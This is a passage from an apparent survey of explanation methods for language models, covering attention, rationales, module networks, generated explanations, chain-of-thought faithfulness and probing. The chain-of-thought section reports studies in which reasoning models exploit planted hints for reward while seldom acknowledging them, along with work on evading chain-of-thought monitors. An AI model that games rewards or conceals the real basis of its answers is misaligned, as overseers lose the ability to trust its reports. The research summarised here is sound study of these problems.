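Large language models are transformers, so they have the mixing problem in every layer. They also have "attention sinks", the first few tokens of a text, which receive a large share of the weight regardless of their meaning. A raw heatmap can therefore highlight a word just because it is at the start of the text. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) questions the assumptions behind such heatmaps that a state deep in the network still represents the word at its position and that weights indicate importance. Brunner and colleagues' results partly support the first assumption, since most words could still be recovered from the states at their positions, even though they contributed little to those states.

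In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) raised the scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in four small language models before the models converted the scores into attention weights. Average attention to these tokens rose by 16–24%. Predictions didn't improve in GPT-2 or a LLaMA model with about a billion parameters, may have got worse in a larger LLaMA model, and showed no net change in the fourth model. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention describes a model's behaviour more than it drives it, and that these tokens matter through the contents of their states. The evidence is thin because the largest model had only 3.2 billion parameters and the researchers confirmed the rise in attention only between tokens five positions apart. Averages over all heads could also hide a few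 heads that matter greatly.

Other researchers now use the weights as inputs for computing an explanation. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) introduces AT2, which learns to combine the weights of different heads to predict the effect of removing part of the input. It does about as well as methods that need much more computation. In *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025) score a token by how consistently it receives the strongest attention across layers. They report faithfulness comparable to more complex techniques, with 30% less delay. According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), combining attention with gradients generally works better than using attention alone.

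Adding up attention across layers does not guarantee faithfulness. Lyu and colleagues describe two such methods from 2020, attention flow and attention rollout. Attention flow gives Shapley values under certain conditions, but attention rollout did almost as badly as raw weights in a later test of whether scores correctly distinguish words that support a prediction from words that count against it.

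### What the label hid

Like other word scores, attention weights don't determine an answer. In the three-word example, weights of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7 gave a probability of 0.85, but the same weights would give 0.15 if the states were 2, 0 and −3. The weights set how much of each state goes into the sum, but they don't show what the states contain or how they came to contain it.

Danilevsky and colleagues' definition of "self-explaining" covers attention weights because the model makes them available while predicting, but it also covers every other number the network computes during prediction. The label is also a poor guide to which scores to trust, since a reader who preferred self-explaining methods on principle would choose raw attention weights over AT2. AT2 is post-hoc by either of the surveys' meanings, because someone has to fit it to a trained model and apply it to a finished answer.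 Yet its developers fitted it to the measured effects of removing parts of the input, whereas nothing in ordinary training makes raw attention weights match those effects.

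## Do models built to show their reasoning explain themselves by construction?

Models built to show their reasoning explain themselves only in part. Attention weights can mislead because a prediction may depend on information that the weights don't show. Two other designs are meant to avoid this problem by making the prediction depend on the explanation. Select-then-predict models choose some words from a text and predict from those alone, while neural module networks turn a question into a program and run it. But the networks that produce and use these explanations are still opaque, and they can perform computations that the explanation doesn't reveal.

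### Predicting from selected words

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained two networks together. A selector reads the whole text and gives each word a probability of staying in. A predictor then reads only the words that stayed, which form the rationale. Nobody tells the selector which words are the right ones. Instead, training minimises the average of this cost:

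cost = ‖enc(z, x) − y‖² + λ₁ Σ zₜ + λ₂ Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

Here zₜ is 1 if the selector keeps word t of the text x and 0 if it drops the word, enc(z, x) is the predictor's output, and y is the correct rating. The first term is the error of a prediction made from the rationale alone. The second penalises long rationales. The third penalises fragmented rationales by counting switches between kept and dropped words.

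In their main experiments, Lei and colleagues set λ₂ to twice λ₁. For "The plot is thin, but the acting is superb", keeping "acting is superb" would add a penalty of 5λ₁ (three words and one switch). Keeping "thin", "acting" and "superb" would add 13λ₁ (three words and five switches), so training would favour this rationale only if it reduced the prediction error by more than the extra 8λ₁. A nine-word text has 512 possible selections, and a typical review in their data had 145 words. Training therefore samples a few selections for each text and adjusts the selector to make those with a lower total of prediction error and penalty more likely.

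The data were beer reviews with separate ratings for appearance, smell and palate. In about 1,000 reviews, people had marked which sentences dealt with each aspect. When the model predicted the rating for appearance, 96.3% of the words it selected came from sentences about appearance, compared with 80.6% of the words that an attention model weighted most. For palate, the figures were 80.2% and 65.3%.

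These results are evidence of plausibility, not faithfulness, and they depended on the choice of training data. A beer's ratings for different aspects tend to rise and fall together, so a model might learn to predict appearance from remarks about taste. Rationales that showed those remarks would score badly on this test, even though the predictor had used them. Lei and colleagues therefore trained on reviews in which the correlation was weaker.

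The design guarantees that the predictor never receives the dropped words. If the rationale leaves out "thin", that word can affect the prediction only by affecting which other words the selector keeps. An attention weight of zero does not guarantee this. But the design does not limit how much of the decision the selector makes.

### Selectors that make the decision

*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) shows that a model built to give rationales can still fail to explain its decisions. In its example, an opaque classifier processes the full text, and the model selects the first word if the classification is positive or the first two if it is negative. A predictor then learns to recover the classification from the selection. The combined model is as accurate as the classifier inside it, but its rationales explain nothing. A subtler version selects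 the three most positive words for a positive classification and the three most negative for a negative one. These rationales would look sensible to any reader, although the opaque classifier still makes every decision.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, use the term "Trojan explanation" for a rationale that carries information in a way its readers wouldn't expect. To test whether ordinary training produces anything similar, they trained a new classifier to guess a select-then-predict model's decision from only the positions of the selected words. The models they tested included the 2016 design, a 2019 version by Bastings, Aziz and Titov that uses a different training method, and FRESH, which trains the selector and the predictor separately.

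| Percentage of decisions guessed correctly | Full film reviews | Sentences from film reviews | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50.0 | 50.0 | 25.0 |
| Lei and colleagues | 69.1 | 59.7 | 41.4 |
| Bastings, Aziz and Titov | – | 62.8 | 42.4 |
| FRESH | 54.2 | 52.2 | 35.4 |

The positions clearly contain information about the decision, though less on these datasets when the two networks train separately. As Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge, this doesn't prove that the predictor uses the positions. They would contain some information even if the selector only gathered evidence, for example if favourable reviews tended to give their verdict earlier than unfavourable ones. But the architecture doesn't prevent the predictor from using them.

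A rationale can also mislead when the predictor does use the words in it. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine the review "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short". Suppose that "Iran" is strongly associated with negative reviews in the training data, and that the selector has learned to imitate rationales written by people, who would avoid giving a country as a reason. The selector could classify the review as negative because of "Iran" but pass only "disappointed" to the predictor. That word is an unreliable clue by itself, since people also write "not disappointed", but it becomes reliable if the selector passes it on only after classifying a review as negative. Someone reading the rationale would see an innocent mistake, even though replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would change the prediction. An auditor could catch this by changing words outside the rationale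 and rerunning the whole model.

Zheng and colleagues ran a related test on two models that rate sentences from film reviews. They replaced one word at a time with a near-synonym, such as "author" for "writer", and counted only replacements that left the predicted rating unchanged. The rationale changed in 22.6% of cases for the 2016 design and 33.5% for the 2019 one. Most changes were small. In the 2019 model, about three quarters added or dropped a single word. It is harder to excuse that over 70% of the changes in that model affected words other than the replaced one, often five or more words away.

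Unstable rationales aren't necessarily unfaithful, because the predictor received different words each time. But people can't tell what the selector responds to. After seeing ten examples, graduate students who knew machine learning tried to match rationales to the original and altered sentences. They got 45 of 80 right, when guessing would have got about 40. Zheng and colleagues ask what is interpretable about a model whose selector and predictor are both opaque. A fair answer is that a person can see which words the selector passes to the predictor, which is useful but doesn't show how either one reasons.

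Predicting from a few words can also reduce accuracy. Jacovi and Goldberg compared select-then-predict models with similar models that read the full text. The 2016 design made 22% more errors on one set of film reviews and 160% more on another. An increase of 160% would take an error rate from 5% to 13%. The loss of accuracy varied widely, and in a few cases there was none.

They propose reversing the order. The predictor first makes its prediction from the full text, the selector then searches for words that support it, and a final check confirms that the predictor gives the same answer from those words alone. This doesn't reduce accuracy, and the selector can't influence a prediction that has already been made. But it makes the explanation post-hoc by Danilevsky and colleagues' definition. Zheng and colleagues prefer to keep the rationale before the prediction and want selectors that people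 can understand.

Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that the reversed order guarantees only that the highlighted words support the decision, not that they include everything behind it. For example, the predictor could call the film review negative because of "Iran", and "disappointed" would still pass the check if that word alone also produced a negative verdict.

### Programs made of learned modules

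A neural module network might answer "Are there more donuts than bagels in the image?" by turning it into the program compare(count(donuts), count(bagels)). Each operation is a module, a small network that passes its output to the next one. A person can read the program and inspect each module's output. The architecture guarantees that these modules run in this order, but not that the "count" module actually counts. Training usually rewards only the correct final answer, so the modules can divide the work in any way that produces it.

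*Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) checked whether modules perform the operations they are named for. For the phrase "red car", the program is filter[red](find[car]), in which "find" should mark every car and "filter" should keep the red ones. But the network's representation of "car" may already contain information about "red", through the same mixing that undermines attention weights. "Find" can then learn to mark only red cars, which leaves "filter" with nothing to do, though the final answer may still be right.

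Their main test used sentences that were true or false of a pair of images. For 536 examples, annotators marked the objects that each module should have picked out. The researchers used F1 to measure how well the modules' outputs matched these annotations. They supplied the correct programs so that errors in translating the sentences into programs wouldn't affect the result. The highest possible score was 0.89, because the system that proposes objects misses some of them.

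| Version of the model | Accuracy | Match with annotations (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Similar network without modules | 71.7% | – |
| Flexible "count" module | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| "Count" only adds up probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| "Count" also allows for overlapping objects | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| The same, after training "find" and "filter" on labelled objects | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| The same, with each module shown only its own words | 68.7% | 0.47 |

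The flexible "count" module had direct access to image features, so it could locate objects without relying on "find". In one case it correctly counted three objects although the output of "find" was meaningless for most of the image. A simpler "count" can use only the output of "find", so "find" has to locate more of the objects. Together, the remedies raised the score from 0.11 to 0.47 and lowered accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. Subramanian and colleagues call this loss minimal, which is reasonable, but the new score is only a little over half the possible score.

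Improving the modules doesn't always lower accuracy. On questions about paragraphs of text, training some modules on their intermediate outputs improved a different measure of the match from 11.2 to 6.5 (lower is better). The answer score also rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7. Removing a module that could answer directly from the text improved the match from 9.5 to 6.9, but the answer score fell from 63.5 to 60.8.

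These measures don't distinguish a module that does a different job from one that does the right job badly. The best image model averaged 0.71 for finding dogs and 0.05 for finding safety pins. It may be poor at recognising safety pins, in which case the program accurately describes how the model failed.

In Jacovi and Goldberg's account of misnamed modules, the program correctly describes which network runs when, but people assume that a module called "find" finds things. If the modules were called A, B and C, the program would be just as accurate, but a reader would learn almost nothing from it. Most of its value as an explanation comes from the names, and the architecture doesn't ensure that the modules do what their names suggest.

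### Rudin's case for interpretable models

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes a strong case that self-explaining models have an advantage over post-hoc methods despite these failures. If a separate explanation matched an opaque model perfectly, nobody would need the opaque model, so any such explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it is wrong a tenth of the time, users don't know when.

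Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models are less accurate, at least for data whose features already mean something, such as a person's age or number of past offences. COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, needs more than 130 items of information. A learning algorithm produced a list of three rules that is about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. The explanation is the entire model, so it omits nothing that affects the prediction.

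Rudin also suggests why such models might exist in many fields. Many different models usually fit a finite dataset almost equally well, and a large enough collection of good models probably contains a simple one. This is a conjecture, but it has some support because very different algorithms often reach similar accuracy on the same data. She proposes a rule that nobody should deploy an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable one performs as well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) predicts that such a rule would leave very few opaque models in use for those decisions.

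Text is harder because single words don't have fixed meanings the way ages do. For similar problems with images, Rudin points to networks that compare parts of a photograph with parts of stored training photographs. To identify a bird, such a network might compare the bird's throat with the throat of a known sparrow, then add up the weighted similarities for each species. That sum determines the answer, but the features being compared come from an ordinary neural network, so people can't tell why it treats two throats as similar.

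*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) makes this objection to neural self-explaining models in general. A decision tree is readable in full, whereas attention, module networks and stored examples usually constrain only one part of a model. Rudin accepts that models range from fully transparent to lightly constrained, so the objection doesn't weaken her argument for rule lists. But it does mean that the success of rule lists is poor evidence for trusting a language model with one readable layer.

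### Designs for large language models

Most current work on self-explaining language models is of this partial kind. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work under five headings.

| Design | Example | What a person can see | What stays hidden or gets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional transparency | Additive models, which sum a separate function of each feature | Each feature's contribution | Complex interactions between features |
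| Concept alignment | Concept bottlenecks, which predict named concepts and then use them to predict the answer | Which concepts counted | How the network detected them, and anything outside the list |
| Representational decomposability | Backpack models, which add up fixed lists of numbers for the senses of each word | What each sense contributes | How the network chose the weights |
| Explicit modularisation | Mixtures of experts, which send each token to a few of many subnetworks | Which subnetworks ran | What each subnetwork does |
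| Latent sparsity | Transformers trained to have few connections | Small circuits behind particular behaviours | What the parts mean, and some capability |

Gao and colleagues count a design as intrinsic if its interpretable parts lie on the path to the output, so that changing them changes the output. This excludes LIME but not the failures described above, because changing a Trojan rationale changes the prediction, and changing the output of a misnamed "find" module can too. Meeting the criterion shows that a part affects the output, but not that people have understood what the part does.

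The evidence that these designs explain themselves faithfully is limited. According to Gao and colleagues, most evaluations measure proxies such as sparsity or how separate the modules are, but a sparse network can still have parts that respond to several unrelated things. Researchers have tested most of the designs only at small or moderate scale.

Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters from the company Guide Labs, is a large-scale exception. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how they placed a layer of concepts just before the model's output. The score for each possible next token, before its conversion into a probability, is exactly

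score = sum of the concepts' contributions + residual

Suppose the score for "superb" is 5.0, with 2.5 from a concept labelled "film criticism", 1.5 from "praise" and a residual of 1.0. Removing the contribution of "praise" would lower the score by exactly 1.5. The residual is the part of the score that no concept accounts for, so reporting it shows how incomplete the explanation is.

To train Steerling-8B, the team built a library of over 33,000 concepts and used an automatic annotator to label more than a trillion tokens of text. The model came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size, which had used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In smaller experiments, the concept layer reduced performance slightly, and the reduction didn't grow with scale.

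Despite the word "self-explaining", Madsen and colleagues don't claim that people can understand the whole model, and an ordinary transformer still computes the concepts. They also distinguish causal faithfulness (a concept's effect on the output) from semantic faithfulness (whether its label is accurate and how much of the prediction the concepts cover). For example, a concept labelled "sports" might also carry information about gender. The sum would still give the concept's exact effect on the score, but it wouldn't show that the label is incomplete, so a reader would draw the wrong conclusion about why the model chose the word. A "find" module that finds only red cars has the same problem.

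## Is an explanation that the model writes self-explaining or post-hoc?

An explanation that a model writes in ordinary sentences can be self-explaining or post-hoc, depending on whether the model could use it in making the prediction. Surveys have classified even the same system differently. CAGE (Commonsense Auto-Generated Explanations) answers multiple-choice questions about everyday life and writes a sentence explaining each answer. Danilevsky and colleagues classify it as self-explaining, Madsen and colleagues (2021) as post-hoc, and Lyu and colleagues as a model that predicts and explains jointly. All three surveys cite the same paper, *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (Rajani, McCann and colleagues, 2019).

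### Two settings in one paper

One question in CAGE's dataset asks what people eating a hamburger with friends are trying to do, with the choices "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". Paid workers saw each question with its correct answer and wrote a reason, in this case "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time". The first GPT, a language model, then learned to write similar sentences.

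Rajani and colleagues call their main setting reasoning. The language model receives the question and the options, but not the answer, and writes an explanation. A separate BERT classifier then reads the question and the explanation and chooses an option. They also tried the reverse order, which they call rationalization. In that setting, the language model also receives the predicted answer, and it continues a text that ends with that answer and the word "because".

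Much of the disagreement comes from these two settings. Madsen and colleagues, whose survey covers post-hoc methods, describe only rationalization. Lyu and colleagues describe the main setting and classify joint models as self-explanatory, which is compatible with Danilevsky and colleagues' label. But Lyu and colleagues' self-explanatory family also includes models that predict first and explain afterwards, which are post-hoc by their survey's definition.

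Danilevsky and colleagues also list CAGE as a surrogate model. This label fits poorly because CAGE's language model writes input text for the classifier rather than imitating it.

The classifier used this text. With the explanations, its accuracy on the development questions rose from 63.8% to 72.6%. When Rajani and colleagues rewrote 50 explanations to be misleading, accuracy on those questions fell from 60% to 30%, below the 50% achieved by a classifier without explanations. On a harder version of the dataset, with five options per question, the explanations didn't help (55.7% with them, 56.7% without). One question was where to store spare linens near your socks. The explanation was that a dresser drawer is the only place for linens, but the classifier still didn't choose "dresser drawers".

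In the rationalization setting, it is doubtful whether the explanation depended on the answer at all. The explanations were often identical to those from the main setting, or differed only in word order or in which option they mentioned. People who saw only the explanation guessed the system's answer 42% of the time in both settings, compared with 33% for random guessing among three options. Madsen and colleagues conclude that the language model may not depend on the answer it receives, in which case it would be explaining the question rather than the prediction.

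### Three arrangements

A clearer classification starts from whether the model's prediction depends on its explanation or the reverse. The standard test case is e-SNLI, a dataset from Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) that adds written explanations to SNLI, a collection of about 570,000 sentence pairs. The task is to label each pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral, depending on whether the first sentence (the premise) implies the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. Workers who knew the correct label wrote the explanations. In one pair labelled contradiction, the premise describes an adult in black clothes with a stick, and the hypothesis describes an adult leaving "empty-handed". The worker's explanation was "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed".

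A system can produce this label and explanation in three ways, and in each, the explanation could be good without being the reason for the label.

| Arrangement | What the explainer reads | What the predictor reads | A possible failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict-then-explain | The sentence pair and the predicted label | The pair | "Empty-handed" alone produced the label, and the stick played no part |
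| Explain-then-predict | The pair | Only the explanation | The phrase "so it is not" produced the label, whatever the rest of the sentence meant |
| Joint | The pair | The pair and the explanation | The predictor ignored the explanation |

The failure in the first row is realistic. Camburu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model given only the hypothesis got 67% of SNLI labels right, because words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" appear mostly in contradictions. A predictor that relied on such clues would never use the premise, yet the explainer could still write a sensible sentence about sticks and hands, because it is trained to match explanations written by people who knew nothing about the predictor.

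Camburu and colleagues argue that it is much harder to produce explanations from such clues than labels. They trained one network to predict labels from the hypothesis alone, and another to write explanations from it. On 100 test pairs, the label network got 66 right, while the explanation network scored only 6.83 out of 100 for correct explanations, with partial credit. This shows that a model usually needs the premise to write a good explanation, but not that it needed the premise to predict the accompanying label.

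Camburu and colleagues' predict-then-explain model labelled 83.96% of test pairs correctly, almost the same as the 84.01% for the same design without explanations. But only about 35% of its explanations for correctly labelled pairs were correct. The best explain-then-predict model raised this to 64%, but its label accuracy was lower, at 81.71%. Camburu and colleagues took the 64% figure as a reason to trust more that a correct label had the right reasons behind it. However, the figure comes from comparing explanations with human judgement, so it measures plausibility.

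Explain-then-predict seems to guarantee more than that, because the predictor never sees the sentence pair. Lyu and colleagues describe the intuition as "faithful by construction", a claim also made for extracted rationales, and it has the same weakness here. Kumar and Talukdar (2020) point out in *NILE* that the explainer must work out the correct label before it can write an explanation of it. The predictor then only has to recognise which kind of explanation it has received. On this view, the explainer chooses the label by some unknown process, then writes a justification whose wording conveys that choice to the predictor. The explanation is therefore effectively post-hoc, even though the arrangement looks self-explaining.

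### Label leakage

Researchers call this giveaway wording label leakage. It is very common in e-SNLI, where a network that read only the human explanations predicted the correct label 96.83% of the time. Phrases like "X implies Y" usually accompany entailment, and "X is not the same as Y" suggests contradiction. The leak comes partly from how people phrase their explanations. Camburu and colleagues note that "A woman is a person" could explain both why "A woman is in the park" implies "A person is in the park" and why it contradicts "There is no person in the park". A predictor given only that explanation couldn't tell which label was right.

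Kumar and Talukdar's system, NILE, is an attempt to stop the explainer from deciding. It has three explainers, one for each label, and each always argues for its own label. For the pair about the stick, they might write the following (invented) sentences:

- **Entailment:** An adult who holds a stick is empty-handed.
- **Neutral:** An adult who holds a stick is not necessarily walking away.
- **Contradiction:** An adult who holds a stick cannot be empty-handed.

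A predictor then scores the three explanations. If it reads only the explanations, their wording can't reveal the label, because every pair comes with one explanation of each type. Lyu and colleagues credit NILE with ruling out this shortcut, and they are right about the version that reads only the explanations.

The most accurate versions also give the predictor the sentence pair, which creates a new shortcut. The predictor can tell from an explanation's wording which label it supports, then use only the pair to decide whether that label is correct, without checking the explanation's claims. To prevent this, Kumar and Talukdar added training examples that match a pair with an explanation of the right type from another pair, and trained the predictor to give these mismatches a lower score.

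They tested the predictor with and without this extra training, by replacing all the explanations with random ones of the same type and by removing part of the input. The table gives the percentage of correct labels for one design.

| What the predictor reads | Without mismatched examples | With mismatched examples |
|---|---|---|
| The pair and its own explanations | 91.6 | 91.3 |
| The pair and random explanations of the same types | 88.1 | 35.3 |
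| Only the explanations | 69.4 | 46.1 |
| Only the pair | 33.8 | 33.8 |

Without the extra training, the predictor did nearly as well with unrelated explanations, so it was hardly using their content. An erasure test would not have revealed this. Removing the explanations lowers accuracy to about a third in both columns, but only because this design gives all three labels the same score when nothing distinguishes them. Keeping only the explanations makes the worse predictor look better, at 69.4% compared with 46.1%.

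The fall to 35.3% is good evidence that the extra training made the predictor sensitive to content, but weaker evidence of faithfulness, because the test closely resembles the training. A predictor could pass by rejecting explanations on the wrong topic and otherwise deciding from the pair as before. Kumar and Talukdar acknowledge that other shortcuts may remain, and see NILE's main advantage as making them easy to test for. NILE was also nearly as accurate as a comparable post-hoc system (about 91% compared with 91.5% on the test set).

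NILE is also hard to classify by timing, because each explanation comes before the final decision but is generated to support a label that is already given. Listing the inputs to each network describes the method better than "before" or "after" does.

### Contradictions and predictability

Explanations can also contradict each other. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, searched for inputs that would make an explaining model contradict itself. They found many, including cases where one explanation relied on a dog being in an image and another relied on no dog being in the same image. Kumar and Talukdar cite these contradictions to support their view that explain-then-predict models justify a label they have already chosen.

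But *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) points out, about the same method, that contradictory explanations may both be faithful. If the model did base one prediction on there being a dog and the other on there being no dog, both explanations are accurate and the fault is in how the model makes decisions. A contradiction therefore shows that either the explanations or the model's reasoning is faulty, but not which.

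*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) used a more direct test, measuring whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's output. The usual practice was to compare the model's explanations with human ones. But if the correct answer is A and the model chooses B, an explanation that argues for A will match the human one better, even though it can't be the reason the model chose B.

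Their observer is another language model. It tries to predict the output from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both together. An explanation counts as leaking if the observer succeeds with the explanation alone. For each output, the gain is

gain = (1 if correct with both, otherwise 0) − (1 if correct with the input alone, otherwise 0)

and the final score gives leaking and non-leaking explanations equal weight:

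LAS = ½ × (average gain for leaking explanations + average gain for non-leaking explanations)

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak. For those 80, the observer predicts 76 outputs correctly with both and 56 with the input alone, an average gain of 0.25. For the other 20, it predicts 9 with both and 11 with the input alone, an average gain of −0.10. Overall, the explanations seem to help, since the observer's accuracy rises from 67% to 85%. But the LAS score is only 0.075, because the explanations were useful only when they gave the answer away. (These numbers are invented.)

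The adjustment matters because most explanations, including good ones, leak the answer. Hase and colleagues estimate that human explanations do so about 85% of the time in CAGE's dataset and 97% in e-SNLI. They don't treat leakage as a fault in itself.

Hase and colleagues compared four designs, including CAGE's main setting and the predict-then-explain model from e-SNLI. Designs whose explainer knew which answer to defend scored higher than designs whose explainer saw only the input. The best design, which like NILE wrote an explanation for every possible answer before choosing one, scored nearly as high as human explanations. So the explanations that resemble rationalization helped the observer more in predicting the output. This is useful, but as Hase and colleagues recognise, simulatability is related to faithfulness but not the same as it. An explanation can help someone predict what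 a model will do without describing how the model does it.

### Reasoning before the answer and justification after it

A large language model needs no separate explainer, and whether its explanation is self-explaining or post-hoc depends on whether it comes before or after the answer. The model writes one token at a time, and each token can depend on all the text before it. The answer can therefore depend on reasoning the model wrote first, but a justification that a user asks for afterward can't have contributed to the answer.

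Reasoning written before the answer and a justification requested afterwards are both often called self-explanations, because the same model writes everything. By the surveys' definitions, only the reasoning could be self-explaining. The justification is predict-then-explain, even though it comes from the model that made the prediction. Unlike an outside explainer, that model can still draw on its internal states from reading the question, but ordinary training doesn't reward it for reporting those states accurately.

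Writing the reasoning first became common with chain-of-thought prompting. The prompt usually contains a few worked examples, and the model writes similar steps before answering a new question. This often makes answers to complex questions much more accurate, but Lyu and colleagues find no guarantee that the steps are faithful, because the answer doesn't have to follow from them. The model still has the question as input when it writes the answer, as the classifier in CAGE did, so this is a joint arrangement.

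Some systems remove this freedom by having the model write its reasoning as a computer program, which an ordinary interpreter then runs to get the answer. Lyu and the survey's other authors consider the program a faithful account of how the answer follows, though Lyu also helped build one such system. The program still doesn't show how the model came to write it. Danilevsky and colleagues noted the same gap in systems for maths word problems.

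A lot can depend on how a model writes a proof. ProofWriter, a 2021 system that decides whether a statement follows from a set of premises, has two versions that might produce the same proof. One writes the whole proof at once, and Lyu and colleagues warn that it may not "believe" the proof it has written. The other derives and checks one step at a time, so each step is available before the next begins.

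### What the tests of language models found

The best-known early test of chain-of-thought faithfulness is *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023). It tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on questions from 13 reasoning tasks, using prompts biased towards a particular answer. In one version, the correct option in every worked example was (A). In another, the user suggested an answer. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points when the bias pointed to wrong answers. Turpin and colleagues read 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, and only one mentioned the bias.

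The models may still have used their written steps. The bias may have changed the steps, which then led to the biased answer. In that case the answer depended on the explanation, but the explanation left out the bias. Kumar and Talukdar described this problem in explain-then-predict models, and making the answer depend on the text doesn't solve it.

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes into it. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need the text. The answer depended heavily on the reasoning on some tasks and only a little on others. Larger models tended to rely on it less on most of the tasks. By this test, the same model can be self-explaining on one task and in effect post-hoc on another.

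In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) used consistency checks to test explanations requested separately from the answer. With the film review, they would ask a model for its verdict and for the words that mattered most. If it named "superb", they would remove that word and ask for a verdict on the altered review in a new conversation. An unchanged verdict would count against the explanation. They also asked models to edit a text so that the verdict would change, and to black out everything relevant to the verdict.

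The results depended on the model, the task and the type of explanation. On sentiment, edited texts were more faithful for Llama 2, lists of important words for Mistral, and blacked-out texts for Falcon 40B. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy concluded that people shouldn't trust self-explanations in general. Their checks share some limits with erasure tests, including trouble with words that support the same answer.

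Explanations that a model writes on request aren't necessarily worse than those from the post-hoc methods they might replace. *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues, 2023) asked ChatGPT to score the importance of words in film reviews and compared its scores with those from LIME and from removing words. ChatGPT's scores did about as well on tests of faithfulness and took much less computation to produce, but they often disagreed with the other scores about which words mattered.

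These studies used models that wrote out reasoning because a prompt asked them to. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested two reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering. The models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one option, such as a user's suggestion or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed a model's answer to the hinted option, the researchers checked whether the chain of thought mentioned that the model had used the hint. On average, it did in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1.

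Claude's unfaithful chains of thought were longer on average than its faithful ones, so the missing acknowledgements weren't due to a lack of space. Chen and colleagues also trained models in settings where they could earn a reward for an incorrect answer by following a planted hint. The models learned to exploit the hint on more than 99% of questions, but in five of six settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

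Hints are a hard test in one respect, because a model can use one without writing any reasoning. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes reasoning that is a rationalization from reasoning that does part of the computation. When the researchers made the hinted behaviour hard enough to need several steps, the models had to write those steps down, and a monitor could see them. This supports using chains of thought to detect complex plans more than it supports treating them as complete explanations. A gender bias in judging job applications, for instance, needs no intermediate steps and could still be missing from the text.

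Under this distinction, the classification of a written explanation can also change as models improve. If one model can solve a problem only by writing out the steps, its successor may solve the same problem before writing anything. The same steps, written by the successor, would then justify an answer it had already reached.

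## Where do probing classifiers and studies of internal parts fit?

If a model can reach an answer before writing anything, evidence of how it did so has to come from its internal states. On the surveys' axes, probing classifiers and most later tools for studying those states count as post-hoc, because they work on a trained model, and white-box, because they need its internals. Some of these tools only find information that a model encodes, while others test whether the model uses it. This difference matters more for explaining a prediction than whether a method is local or global, or post-hoc or self-explaining.

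### How a probing classifier works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a network that compares pairs of sentences keeps track of verb tense. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, describe the usual procedure and stress the need for its last step:

1. Freeze the trained network so that its weights no longer change.
2. Run sentences of known tense through the network and save its internal states.
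3. Train a small classifier, the probe, to predict the tense from those states alone.
4. Test the probe on new sentences and compare its accuracy with a control.

The simplest control is to guess the most common label every time. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained probes on BERT's states. One probe labelled names of people, places and so on with 93.5% accuracy, and another labelled each word's grammatical role, such as subject or object, with 76.0% accuracy. The second result is more impressive because constant guessing gets only 11.4% of the roles right. It gets 86.1% of the name labels right, since few words belong to names.

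Beating that control isn't enough, because earlier work cited by Elazar and colleagues found that probes can also do better than chance on labels that are noise. A stricter control is to repeat the analysis on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) cites reports that probing, feature attribution and even causal analyses can yield plausible explanations of such networks. The title refers to a 2009 study that scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because it didn't correct for the number of comparisons. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test every explanation against a stated alternative.

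### A method without an agreed place

Danilevsky and colleagues left out probing and other work on a model's general behaviour. Luo and colleagues made probing one of their three groups of local methods, although they defined local methods as those that explain single instances. Madsen and colleagues called it global, and so did Søgaard, because a probe has parameters fitted to a sample. Lyu and colleagues excluded it because it shows what a model encodes rather than why the model makes a prediction.

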